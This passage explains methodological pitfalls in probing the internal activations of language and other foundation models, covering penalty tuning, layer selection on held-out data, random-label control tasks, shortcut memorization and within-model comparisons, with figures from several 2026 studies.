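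Researchers then need to tune the penalty separately for each model on validation data, over a range wide enough to include each model's best value. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain scans, tries nine penalty strengths that span a factor of 100 million. Sometimes the exact value hardly matters, but a researcher can only know this after trying several. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a sharp rise in accuracy between two layers appeared at every penalty across a 10,000-fold range.

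Choosing a layer also requires data separate from the test set, because the best of many layers will score well partly by luck. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found in *Character Information in Language Models* that choosing the best layer on the test data overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The bias didn't grow with depth, but 0.019 is enough to reverse the result of a close comparison.

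Training a probe on random labels helps measure how much of its score comes from the probe itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task in 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Held-out accuracy was close to one third in every model, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. The larger models therefore gained no visible advantage from their width.

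Simply shuffling labels can fail to reveal shortcuts that a probe uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that if each word always has the same random label, a probe can succeed by memorizing words that appear in both the training and test data. Using different words in the two sets prevents this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes trained on the real labels still scored higher than these controls, by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

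The task must also be hard enough to distinguish the models. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median probe accuracy was 0.998 or 0.999 at three points in one model's training, which leaves almost no room for a ranking.

Acharya and colleagues used a comparison within each model to help rule out an artifact. They probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for properties such as a word's last letter. They standardized the activations but used one fixed penalty, which could favor the larger models, which are usually wider. At the point where the model is about to answer a question about the last letter, probe accuracy rose with model size (correlation 0.73), but in the first quarter of the layers it did not. A model's width is the same in every layer, so width alone is unlikely to explain the trend.
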